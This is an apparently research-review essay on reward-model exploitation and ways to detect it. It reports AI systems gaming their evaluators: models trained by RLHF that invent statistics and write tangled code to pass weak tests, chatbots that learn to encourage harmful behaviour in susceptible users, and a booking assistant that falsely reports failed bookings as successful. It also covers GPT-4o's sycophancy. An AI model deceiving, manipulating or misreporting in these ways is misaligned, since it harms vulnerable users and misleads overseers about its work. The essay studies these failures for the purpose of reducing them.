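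Yuan and colleagues report that the averaged models still exploited biases that the reward models shared. Another way of combining the nine reward models did better with GPT-4, but its pictures scored lower with several of them.

Yuan and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the reward models whose results GPT-4 had preferred, which raised the score GPT-4 gave FLUX.1 Fill from 87.6 to 89.2. Because GPT-4 both determined the weights and graded the results, some of that gain may come from its quirks. Yuan and colleagues warn that such weighting may make exploitation worse.

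### Sexualised and uniform pictures

Abdel Magid and colleagues looked for biases about people in reward models. They left the image generators unchanged and adjusted the random noise that a generator turns into a picture, in 100 small steps that each raised a reward model's score. The prompt stayed the same, so any change in the person shown came from the reward model's influence.

Some prompts asked for a full-body photo of a man or woman doing something ordinary, such as eating a pizza. Optimising for PickScore made an automated classifier flag more of the pictures as not safe for work, with a rise of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The proportion of visible skin, used to measure loss of clothing, also increased more for women.

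Other prompts named an occupation without mentioning race or gender. The researchers searched for starting noise that produced, for example, a Black female doctor, and then optimised the picture. The table shows how many pictures of people who were not White at the start were classified as White after optimisation.

| Reward model | Share reclassified as White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
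| CLIP | 36.2% |

CLIP is a model that scores how well a picture matches a text. Pictures of White people were nearly always still classified as White after the score was raised. When the researchers lowered the score instead, pictures of the other groups mostly kept their classification, so the change in those groups when the score was raised can't be just a side effect of altering the picture. HPS and ImageReward also ranked White faces highest among matched portraits, even for prompts with words such as "dishonest", so they evidently weren't rewarding White faces only for matching flattering descriptions.

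Optimizing images for PickScore tends to undress the people in them. This looks like a quirk of PickScore, since the other reward models had weaker effects. Its raters were anonymous visitors to a web app, who may well have chosen revealing pictures more often than annotators following instructions would. HPS and ImageReward both favor White faces, so a developer who checked one against the other would miss the bias. Its source is harder to identify, because it could come from the raters' own preferences or from the mix of people in the pictures they saw, and an audit of the reward models alone can't distinguish these.

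### When more selection makes things worse

So far the amount of selection has been fixed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured over-optimisation under *best-of-n* selection, in which a language model writes *n* answers and a reward model keeps the one it scores highest.

Nobody could ask people to grade that many answers, so a large reward model played the part of the human evaluators. Smaller reward models learned from its judgements and did the selecting. The large model's score was therefore true quality by definition, and any shortfall came from errors that the smaller models made in copying it. The true quality of the selected answers, measured from its starting level, followed this formula closely:

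R = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

Here *d* is the square root of the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the selected answers differ, as a group, from what the generator would have produced without selection. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The number *a* says how well the reward model guides the early selection, and *b* says how quickly it goes wrong. With the invented values *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25, the results are:

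| Answers to choose from | *d* | True quality R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 15 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 100,000 | 3.24 | 0.61 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

True quality peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* = 2, or about the best of 150 answers. By *d* = 4 it has fallen back to its starting value, although the reward model's score has kept rising. Picking the best of only 15 answers already gets 89% of the greatest possible gain. A more accurate reward model moves the peak to a larger *d*. If *b* were 0.125, quality would peak at *d* = 4 instead, and the peak would be twice as high.

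In the earlier model with independent, normally distributed errors, value could not fall. Here it falls, so these reward models' errors must have been of a more harmful kind. The original study found that larger reward models and those trained on more data held up better.

Later work on images found the same rise and fall but did not test the formula itself. As Shen and colleagues gave HPSv2 more candidates and more training examples, the pictures' scores from several reward models kept rising, while their scores from GPT-4 dropped considerably in the later stages.

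In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on CLIP's score alone. They also tracked three other reward models. ICT mainly scores how well an image matches the prompt, while HPS and HP predict what people prefer.

| Score | Change after 200 steps | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (used in training) | +3.4% | +7.3% |
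| ICT | +0.3% | +6.2% |
| HPS | −0.1% | −2.8% |
| HP | −0.1% | −4.4% |

The first 200 steps did almost no harm. After that, the pictures matched their prompts better but became less attractive. ICT scores rose along with CLIP scores, so not all of the CLIP gain came from that evaluator's quirks. Evaluators can disagree because they measure different things, and a developer who checked only ICT would have missed the loss of attractiveness.

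Ba and colleagues suggest that training goes too far partly because the usual methods push every picture towards the same target, even though some prompts can earn much higher scores than others. An accurate picture of a grey pebble can't score as well as one of a coral reef at sunset, so the generator may raise the score by making the pebble glow.

In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator on their own reward model and used PickScore as an outside check. Both scores rose at first, but then PickScore's stalled or fell. Late in training, people began to appear in scenes whose prompts hadn't mentioned any, and pictures shifted towards anime unless the prompt asked for realism. Penalties for drifting from the original generator delayed these effects.

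The unrequested people may reflect a preference for images of people that the reward model learned and that most human evaluators share. Picbreeder's users also filled their site with faces and creatures. Even so, a user who asked for an empty beach would be annoyed to get an image with a person in it.

### What human raters have confirmed

In the inpainting study, 30 volunteers compared pictures without knowing which model had made them. They preferred BrushNet trained on the averaged rankings to the original BrushNet in 40% of comparisons and called 43% a tie. For FLUX.1 Fill, the figures were 45% and 40%. The volunteers confirmed that training on the averaged rankings made the pictures better than no preference training did, but they didn't compare it with training on HPSv2 or PickScore alone.

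They also did not rate brightness, detail or colour. Yuan and colleagues did check GPT-4 against people on 500 pairs, and found that it chose the same picture as people 86% of the time, compared with 82% for HPSv2 and 80% for PickScore. Because GPT-4 matched people only slightly more often than the reward model HPSv2 did, its judgements are suggestive but not conclusive evidence of HPSv2's faults.

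Ba and colleagues also report that people preferred pictures from the researchers' method of combining reward models in nearly 80% of comparisons, but people were again judging finished pictures. Automated classifiers produced the figures on sexualised and White-looking pictures. Liu and colleagues noticed the unrequested people and the drift to anime in their own examples, but gave no count.

### Length and formatting

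Language models can earn higher scores by making an answer look good. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that this happens because a reward model has to combine many human criteria into one number. That number captures easily measured features, such as length, tidy formatting and a deferential tone, better than it captures sound reasoning. These features also take less work to produce, since adding three bullet points to a wrong answer is much easier than correcting it.

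The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, has the same problem with human voters. A visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model with the same kind of formula that reward models use to turn scores into odds. Voters tend to favour long replies with headings, bold text and lists, so a developer can climb the ranking by making a model wordier.

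In 2024 the site's operators introduced *style control*. They added the differences in length and formatting between the two replies to the formula, which lets them estimate how much each contributes to a win. Length mattered far more than formatting.

Suppose model X beats model Y in 60% of votes, and X's replies are usually twice as long. If doubling a reply's length would by itself raise its chance of winning from 50% to 56%, X would win only about 54% of votes if both models' replies were the same length.

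This adjustment can remove too much. If X writes longer replies because it explains things that Y leaves out, style control takes away some of the advantage X deserved. It can also remove too little, because it covers only the features that someone thought to count. It has no term for flattery, emojis, or a confident manner that makes a false answer persuasive.

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 Meta released a language model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a leaderboard score of 1417, which put it in second place. But that score came from an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation and that the public couldn't download. Its replies tended to be long and chatty, with many emojis.

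Meta's announcement had mentioned that the score came from an experimental chat version, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. The site published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so people could read the replies, and it tightened its rules. When voters judged the downloadable version, it came 32nd.

Style control lowered the experimental version only from second place to fifth. Either the version was better in ways unrelated to style, or evaluators liked it largely for features that style control doesn't adjust for.

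The fall to 32nd place is good evidence that the advertised score was a poor guide to the released model. It is weaker evidence of a quirk of the evaluators, because the same evaluators judged both versions. Many people who read the published replies found them tiresome, but they had chosen to look into a scandal and knew which model they were reading. A fairer test would show both versions' replies, unlabelled, to people who use a chatbot all day for work, who might have less patience with emojis than someone who asks one question and votes.

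## Language models that convince evaluators when they are wrong

When a search produces claims, researchers can often check whether they are true and measure that separately from how much evaluators like them. For example, users can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should use emojis, but a reply that says a flight leaves at nine when it leaves at seven is bad however friendly it sounds.

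Without an answer key, it is hard to tell whether a search has improved anything. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate a set of research ideas from 0 to 10, then another set, typically about three weeks later. One idea appeared in both sets. Each researcher's two ratings of it agreed only moderately, and a rating had to change by about 4.4 points before one could be confident that the researcher's opinion had changed. Between rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned a language model to the first ratings and used it to pick new ideas. The new ideas appeared better, but the improvement vanished once they allowed for the change in ratings of the repeated idea. That change averaged only 0.44 points and may have been chance, so it is hard to say whether the new ideas were any better.

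An answer key doesn't drift in this way. It captures only part of considered value, because a true answer can still be useless to the person who asked. But hardly anyone who asks a factual question would, on reflection, want a false answer. If people approve an answer only because they haven't noticed that it is false, its immediate appeal exceeds its considered value.

### Approval and accuracy

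The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right, and evaluators approve 40 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. The table shows two ways training could raise the overall approval rate from 60% to 70%.

| | Before training | After, if wrong answers become more convincing | After, if more answers are right |
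|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Right answers approved | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Wrong answers approved | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 60% | 40% |

A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell whether evaluators are approving half as many wrong answers as before or one and a half times as many.

### An experiment with timed evaluators

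In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing to people. They used two tasks with answer keys. In one, a model received a question about a long passage, chose between two answers, and argued for its choice. The key came from people who had read the passage without a time limit and agreed on the right answer, so it was close to a considered judgement. In the other task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, of which there were 34 on average.

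The researchers used small models from 2023, Llama 2 7B for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder 7B for the programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of answers and arguments from the same task and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. Because they didn't have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, they watched how evaluators checked programs. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests.

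Thirty-five experienced readers hired online judged the answers to questions, with three minutes for each. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. For each task, they judged answers to 250 problems from the model before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. If an evaluator wasn't sure, the answer counted as rejected.

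| Setting | Change in approval | False-positive rate, before and after | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. With the reward model for this task, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time about which of two answers was correct, which is worse than chance. The false-positive rates cover only the problems that both versions got wrong, roughly 100 in each setting, so the trained model was not judged on harder questions.

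Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the errors. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions answered by either version of the model, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version. A few gullible evaluators can't explain the errors either, because at least 71% of the evaluators in each setting made more errors after training.

Wen and colleagues read the answers and the evaluators' comments to find out what training had changed. Before training, the model often invented irrelevant evidence or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards it invented plausible statistics, quoted the passage selectively and stuck to one side. The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators gave up reading it and relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8%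 of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout let evaluators find the mistake.

The researchers also trained models with an *oracle reward*, which scored each answer against the answer key. Accuracy rose, and false positives rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the questions, this training improved the models' answers but not their arguments, and evaluators often said they weren't sure. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than training itself, made the wrong answers more convincing.

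### Whether the setup explains the effect

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for this experiment and found that the model saw only the beginning of each passage. GPT-4o estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't see the passage at all. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter almost every time, "A" in some runs and "B" in others, whatever the question.

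They then fixed the setup for one of the three settings, question answering with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full passage to both the answering model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and made some smaller changes, such as having the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

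The formula S = V + B + e suggests why the missing text matters. A model that can't read the passage can do little to vary V, the correctness of its answer, and a reward model that can't read it can do little to select for V. Most of the gain from selection must then be bias. So I think the original question-answering result greatly overstates how much ordinary preference training misleads people, though it may accurately describe training on questions that neither the model nor its evaluators can answer.

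According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers said the limits were meant to imitate realistic conditions. This is reasonable for the reward models, because the human evaluators had three minutes for a passage that takes perhaps a quarter of an hour to read. It's harder to defend hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. Their claim that the original paper never mentioned these limits isn't quite fair, because an appendix lists what the reward models received without including the passage, though a reader could easily miss this.

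Accuracy on the questions rose in the oracle run, which complicates the criticism. The model could apparently learn something about right answers when the reward depended on them. If that run used the same shortened passages, the missing text can't be the only reason accuracy stayed flat with the other rewards.

The rerun also left out the human evaluators, so it didn't measure how the false-positive rate changed. A more accurate model might still be more convincing when it is wrong. Suppose the false-positive rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as before, while accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. Out of 100 answers, evaluators would approve about 24 wrong ones before training and about 20 afterwards, even though wrong answers had become harder to catch.

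Nobody has rerun the programming task with these problems fixed. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 *tokens* (words or pieces of words), which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. But most descriptions were complete, and the reward did depend on what the program did, so I find this result more convincing than the question-answering one. Two simple tests are still a very weak check, and a developer who used the full set would presumably get something closer to the oracle run.

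### Learning which users to mislead

Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward misleading people. They distinguish paid evaluators from ordinary users, and say that training on users' feedback has already caused this problem in real products. Carroll had earlier co-written *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which describes an experiment with such feedback.

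In the experiment, one language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, and the researchers trained another, Llama 3 8B, on the rated conversations. In each round they used the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones. Llama had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the situations they tested.

When simulated users asked for support with an addiction or an urge to steal, and rewarded encouragement, the model learned within a few rounds to encourage them. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that selling her pharmacy's medicine was more like a temporary loan. When a ticket-booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see, the model also learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip might be a bad idea.

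In those runs every user rewarded bad behaviour, which isn't realistic for people seeking help. Williams and colleagues therefore made most of the therapy users independent-minded people who didn't reward harmful encouragement. The rest, whose profiles suggested that a chatbot could easily influence them, did reward it. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

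The other 98% of users penalise this behaviour only when it happens to them, so their feedback doesn't necessarily train it away. Suppose that harmful encouragement gains a point with a susceptible user and loses a point with anyone else. If the model can't tell users apart, encouragement loses 0.96 points on average (0.02 − 0.98). But suppose that 90% of susceptible users describe themselves as trusting, and only 1% of other users do. Then about 65% of the people who describe themselves this way are susceptible (0.018/0.0278), and encouraging them gains about 0.29 points on average. The model therefore scores highest by giving harmful encouragement to users who describe themselves as trusting and behaving well with everyone else.

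The model can also identify susceptible users from a cue unrelated to trust. In further runs, where half the users were susceptible, the researchers removed the description of users as gullible, so that their profiles differed only in favourite colour. The model learned to encourage users who liked red and to behave well with those who liked blue. When the users' opening messages were indistinguishable, it had to rely on what they said next, and it made more mistakes. About 75% of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

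These results show what training can produce, but not how often it does so. The researchers designed the users' weaknesses, and the booking tool failed every time. Real people don't have a profile listing their vulnerabilities, though a chatbot that remembers past conversations may gradually collect something similar. Targeted behaviour is also hard to detect from averages. After training with 2% susceptible users, the model scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

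### Sycophancy and the GPT-4o update

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of giving a good answer. Williams and colleagues tested for it with questions from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a 2023 study by Mrinank Sharma and others. One test measures how much a model's accuracy drops when the user follows a quiz question with "I think the answer is" and a wrong answer. In another, the user asks the model to comment on a poem or an argument, sometimes adding that they wrote it or really like it.

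Williams and colleagues cite the 2023 study as evidence that people may reward replies that support their own biases, and that preference training may contribute to sycophancy. They also note that it's unclear how much sycophancy comes from this training and how much comes from the text the model learned from, which includes people flattering one another.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and started withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company had added a reward based on whether users gave replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

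Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, and the company released the update because of the users' positive response.

Users' approval in the trial was less reassuring than it seemed. Their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped to train the model, so their approval was likely to share whatever bias the training had exploited. The expert testers were more independent and had spent longer with the model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

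This looks very much like exploitation in a real product. But the company called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations. It didn't publish a comparison of users' initial and later opinions of the same replies. So we know short-term approval looked good and the company soon judged the model to be worse, but we can't calculate how much of the approval came from bias.

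### Eggs, bright pictures and arguments

The songbird on the polka-dot egg and the reader persuaded by an invented statistic are both responding to a cue that is usually reliable. In nature, an object with strong egg markings is usually an egg, and people who quote exact figures have often looked them up. Selection that rewards the response will favour a stronger cue, whether or not it comes with a real egg or an accurate figure. I think this same basic mechanism explains why training made inpainted pictures too vivid and wrong answers more convincing.

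Unlike an egg or a picture, a language model can adapt to its evaluator. A plaster egg looks the same to every bird. A Picbreeder lineage passes through many users, so tastes that they don't share partly cancel out. A chatbot receives the user's words before it replies, and training can link different words to different replies. It can therefore exploit biases that users don't share, for example by flattering one user's politics and then the opposite politics of the next. A recommender can also adapt to one person, but only by choosing from existing posts, whereas a chatbot can write something new for her.

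The kind of feedback therefore affects which biases training can exploit. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid evaluator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only what works on evaluators in general. A user reveals a good deal about herself before she presses the thumbs-up button, so the model can also learn what works on particular kinds of user. Much the same is true of paid evaluators who chat with the model themselves.

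### Persuasion without intent

A model can convince people of false answers without trying to deceive them, because selection can favour persuasive answers even if nothing in the model represents the evaluator's beliefs or aims to change them. We might call this *selected persuasiveness*. Here, a model *intends* to deceive if it gives a false answer because it expects the answer to create a false belief that will help it get what it is trained to seek. In new situations, a model with only a persuasive habit will probably keep that habit even where it doesn't help, while a model that intends to deceive could look for new ways to do so.

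The evidence from Wen and colleagues fits selected persuasiveness fairly well. The programming model earned its reward by passing simple tests, so it could learn to write programs that pass them without any idea of a human reader. In the question-answering task, the model usually hadn't seen enough of the passage to determine the right answer, so its confident arguments look more like bluffing than lying. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, gives some further support. Wen and colleagues adapted a probe that almost perfectly detects bad code from a model trained to sabotage programs under certain conditions, but it did little better than guessing on their own model. Their model may have had no deceptive intent, or the probe may have measured the wrong thing.

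The booking assistant in the experiment by Williams and colleagues is stronger evidence of intent. It told the user that the booking had gone through even though it had received an error message. The therapy model also treated the same person differently depending on whether her profile described her as easily influenced. When the researchers let that model write out its reasoning before replying, it often expressed a willingness to manipulate the user, usually claiming that this was for her own good. Occasionally it gave a harmful motive without claiming to help her.

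One can also read these results without assuming intent. The favourite-colour result shows that training can produce targeting from an arbitrary association, so a model can learn to encourage people who like red without any concept of gullibility. The model's written reasoning is hard to interpret because it may not reflect how the model reached its reply. The researchers found that this reasoning consistently justified whatever training had rewarded, sometimes by misreading the user's situation, and they drew no firm conclusion about intent.

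A better test would vary whether deception could work. Researchers could tell the trained booking assistant that one user can see the error message, a situation that never came up in its training. If the assistant still claimed that the booking had succeeded, it would seem to be repeating a rewarded phrase. If it admitted the error to that user but kept hiding it from the others, its answers would depend on what each user knew, which is much closer to what we ordinarily mean by an intention to deceive.

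## How to detect exploitation and reduce it

Suppose a company uses an evolutionary algorithm to design phone wallpapers. Users look at each picture for three seconds and rate it out of 100, and the algorithm breeds new pictures from those with the highest ratings. Over several months, the ratings climb and the wallpapers become more vivid. The company can't tell from these ratings whether the wallpapers are getting better or only catchier.

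### Five tests

The company could ask the same users to rate some wallpapers again after a month, or after looking at them for five minutes. If the search has exploited these users, their ratings should fall further for recent wallpapers than for early ones. A fall by itself proves little, because a picture that won a contest probably had some luck. In the earlier example with 15 artifacts, luck accounted for two-thirds of the fall. To allow for this, the company can collect a second quick rating and compare the delayed or five-minute rating with that one instead of the first. Users may also be tired of pictures they have already seen, so the early wallpapers should be as familiar to them as the recent ones.

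Another option is to show the wallpapers to people who took no part in selecting them. If they see less improvement than the original users did, some of the apparent improvement probably came from the original users' quirks. But someone who has rated thousands of wallpapers may have learned to notice good composition that a newcomer misses. If the newcomers come to agree with the original users after some practice, their inexperience caused the disagreement.

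If the company has saved wallpapers from several generations, it can plot quick and slow ratings against the number of selections. A sign of exploitation is that quick ratings keep rising after slow ones have levelled off or begun to fall. But slow ratings may also level off because they are near the top of the scale, and quick ratings may rise because users have become more generous.

The company suspects vivid colour, so it can mute the colours of a recent wallpaper and have people rate it again. If the quick rating falls and the slow one doesn't, the colour was probably adding appeal without value. If both fall equally, people may really value the colour. Muting might also spoil something else, such as the contrast that makes icons easy to read, so the company can also brighten an early wallpaper. In their study of research ideas, Zhang and colleagues put every idea, human or AI, into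 the same template to remove differences in presentation from the start. Style control on LMArena estimates the effect of presentation features statistically, without changing the replies.

Finally, the company can measure how long people keep each wallpaper. If the new ones get much higher ratings but people replace them just as soon as the old ones, the extra appeal didn't last. But someone may keep a wallpaper she dislikes because she never gets round to changing it, or lose one she loves when she buys a new phone. More use can even be a bad sign, as with the videos that viewers found hard to stop watching. Use is better evidence of value when it takes a little effort, such as finding the old wallpaper and putting it on the new phone.

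### A worked log

Suppose the company keeps the following log. The slow ratings come from fresh evaluators who spend five minutes with each wallpaper.

| Generation | Quick ratings by users in the search | Slow ratings by fresh evaluators | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| 20 | 70 | 61 | 9 |
| 40 | 78 | 55 | 23 |

In the first ten generations, quick ratings rose by 12 points and slow ratings by 10, so most of the improvement was real. In the next ten, quick ratings rose by 8 and slow ratings by only 1. By generation 40, quick ratings had risen by another 8 while slow ratings had fallen by 6, so 23 of the 28 points gained in quick ratings since the start were exploitation.

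The company should stop at generation 20, where slow ratings are highest. It can decide this without seeing generation 40, because slow ratings had barely risen since generation 10. The true peak could be anywhere between generations 10 and 40, so if the company has saved the wallpapers from generations 15 and 30, it can have those rated too.

The decision also depends on how precise the ratings are. If individual slow ratings have a standard deviation of 15 and the company collects 50 at each checkpoint, the difference between two checkpoints has a standard error of 3 points. The 1-point gain from generation 10 to 20 could easily be chance, so a company that pays for each generation might as well stop at 10. The later fall of 6 points is twice the standard error, which is reasonably good evidence of a decline. Collecting these 200 ratings would take about 17 hours.

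The gap at generation 40 has two possible sources, because the second group was both new and slower. A third group of fresh evaluators, given only three seconds, would separate them. If this group also rated generation 0 at 50 but rated generation 40 at 70, then 8 of the 23 points would come from the original users' quirks. The other 15 would come from a bias that the newcomers share only when they judge quickly.

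### Whether a later judgement is the right standard

Later ratings also have errors, as the drift study by Zhang and colleagues showed. The AI ideas chosen after tuning scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. Subtracting the change in each researcher's rating of the repeated idea turned that gain into a loss of 0.16, with a margin of error of about 0.6.

The tuned system had little room to do better, because on average nearly half of its ideas had also appeared in the first round. Among the ideas that appeared only once, ratings rose by 0.57 before the correction and by 0.12 after it, which could again be due to chance.

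It isn't clear why the ratings changed, or whether the average changed at all. Practice with the survey is probably not the main cause, because when a separate group of 24 people rated the same seven ideas twice, their ratings rose by 0.13, which was not a significant change. The researchers' priorities seem to have changed less than their scores. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

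A later judgement deserves more weight if the person has meanwhile used the artifact, checked it or thought about it for longer, but not just because it came later. The researchers in this study received no new information about the ideas between rounds, and each time they had 20 to 30 minutes to rate seven ideas, or about three or four minutes per idea. Their second rating was therefore mostly a repeat of the first, and there is no reason to prefer it.

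Even then, the company needs to average over many people and include an unchanged wallpaper each time it collects ratings. Suppose it collects slow ratings of generation 10 in March and generation 20 in April, and the unchanged wallpaper's rating rises from 50 to 53. Generation 20's rating of 61 would then correspond to 58 by March's standards, and the company should have stopped at generation 10. The company could avoid this problem by having people rate all the saved wallpapers in one shuffled session.

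### What ten hours of judgement buys

If people choose badly because they choose quickly, giving them more time should help, but they will make fewer judgements. Ten hours is enough for 12,000 three-second judgements or 120 five-minute ones.

To compare them, take the earlier example in which quick scores have variances of 1 for value, 1 for bias and 2 for noise. Suppose five minutes is enough to remove the bias and reduce the noise variance to 1. The company rates each wallpaper once and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 12,000 scores lies about 3.90 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 120 about 2.57. The formula for the expected gain in value then gives 3.90/2, or about 1.95, for quick judgement and 2.57/√2, or about 1.82, for slow judgement.

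| Use of the ten hours | Gain in value | Gain in bias |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 quick judgements | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 120 slow judgements | 1.82 | 0 |
| 6,000 quick judgements, then slow judgements of the best 60 | about 2.7 | about 0.9 |

Judging quickly yields a slightly better wallpaper than judging slowly, because it covers a hundred times as many, but it also introduces far more bias. Combining the two yields the best wallpaper, because the quick stage removes thousands of poor ones and the slow stage then removes many that only looked good.

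The quick stage doesn't have to be very accurate. With these numbers, the mixture beats slow judgement alone if the correlation between quick scores and value is above about 0.07 (it is 0.5 in the table). The mixture fails if quick scores are unrelated to value, because the company has wasted half its time. It can do real harm if they are negatively related, as they might be late in a search, when the most vivid wallpapers are also the most tiring. Extremely catchy pictures are also a danger, since they could fill all 60 places. Slow judgement alone is better in these cases, or when there are only about 120 wallpapers to judge. If quick judgements are nearly as good as slow ones, there is little reason to include the slow stage.

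Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, found a similar pattern when they trained language models to classify text. They assumed that an accurate label costs 1 unit and a less reliable one costs 0.1. Buying only cheap labels was best with a budget of 64 units or less, and buying only accurate ones was best from 1,024 units upwards. A mixture was best with 256 to 512 units, when they could afford plenty of cheap labels but not enough accurate ones.

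Using the accurate labels for the examples the model was least certain about raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a budget of 257 units, but made no difference with larger budgets. The tasks had right answers, and a small model produced the cheap labels, so the paper's thresholds don't carry over to human taste.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) addresses the related problem of estimating a system's average quality by combining cheap and expensive ratings. It uses a rule to determine whether each item should go to the expensive rater. How well this works depends partly on whether the cheap rater is more reliable on some items than on others. For example, if three-second ratings are accurate for plain wallpapers but unreliable for vivid ones, the company should use more of its slow ratings on the vivid ones. If they are equally unreliable for every wallpaper, the company has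 no such reason to favor any of them.

### Judging after the consequences

More time may not help evaluators who lack the relevant information. A reviewer can think about a research idea all afternoon without learning whether it works. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) therefore had 43 researchers carry out one idea each, 19 written by experts and 24 produced by a system based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on their results. Reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

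| Source of ideas | Overall score before the experiments | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |
| AI | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |

The human ideas lost points too, so reviewers may be harder on finished papers than on proposals. But the AI ideas lost 1.35 points more, which is unlikely to be chance. They ended up below the human ideas, though this final difference could be chance because there were so few ideas. The first scores mostly predicted the later ones poorly. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

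Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the result. The researchers spent fewer hours on AI ideas (94, compared with 113), but reviewers rated the code and its faithfulness to the original idea about equally in both groups. The study shows that reviewers can overrate AI ideas on first impression, but not that selection causes this, because nobody had selected these ideas over many generations for high review scores. The study was also expensive, since paying researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus brought the cost to roughly $2,700 per idea before computing and reviews.

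Simulating the consequences takes far fewer resources, and Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *RLHS*. In one of their settings, a customer asks a chatbot for help choosing a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see which televisions have it. If she rates the conversation immediately, her rating depends on what she expects to get, so the chatbot can earn a higher one by falsely claiming that a television has 8K. *RLHS* instead uses a language model to simulate her decision and show whether the product meets her needs before anyone gives a rating. The chatbot can still influence her decision, but the rating can now take into account whether the television has 8K, which the chatbot can't change.

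Liang and colleagues scored each purchase −1 if the product lacked the required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. When they trained a chatbot on immediate ratings from simulated customers, the customers' satisfaction rose while this purchase score fell below zero. Then 200 people tried chatbots trained in each way:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
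|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

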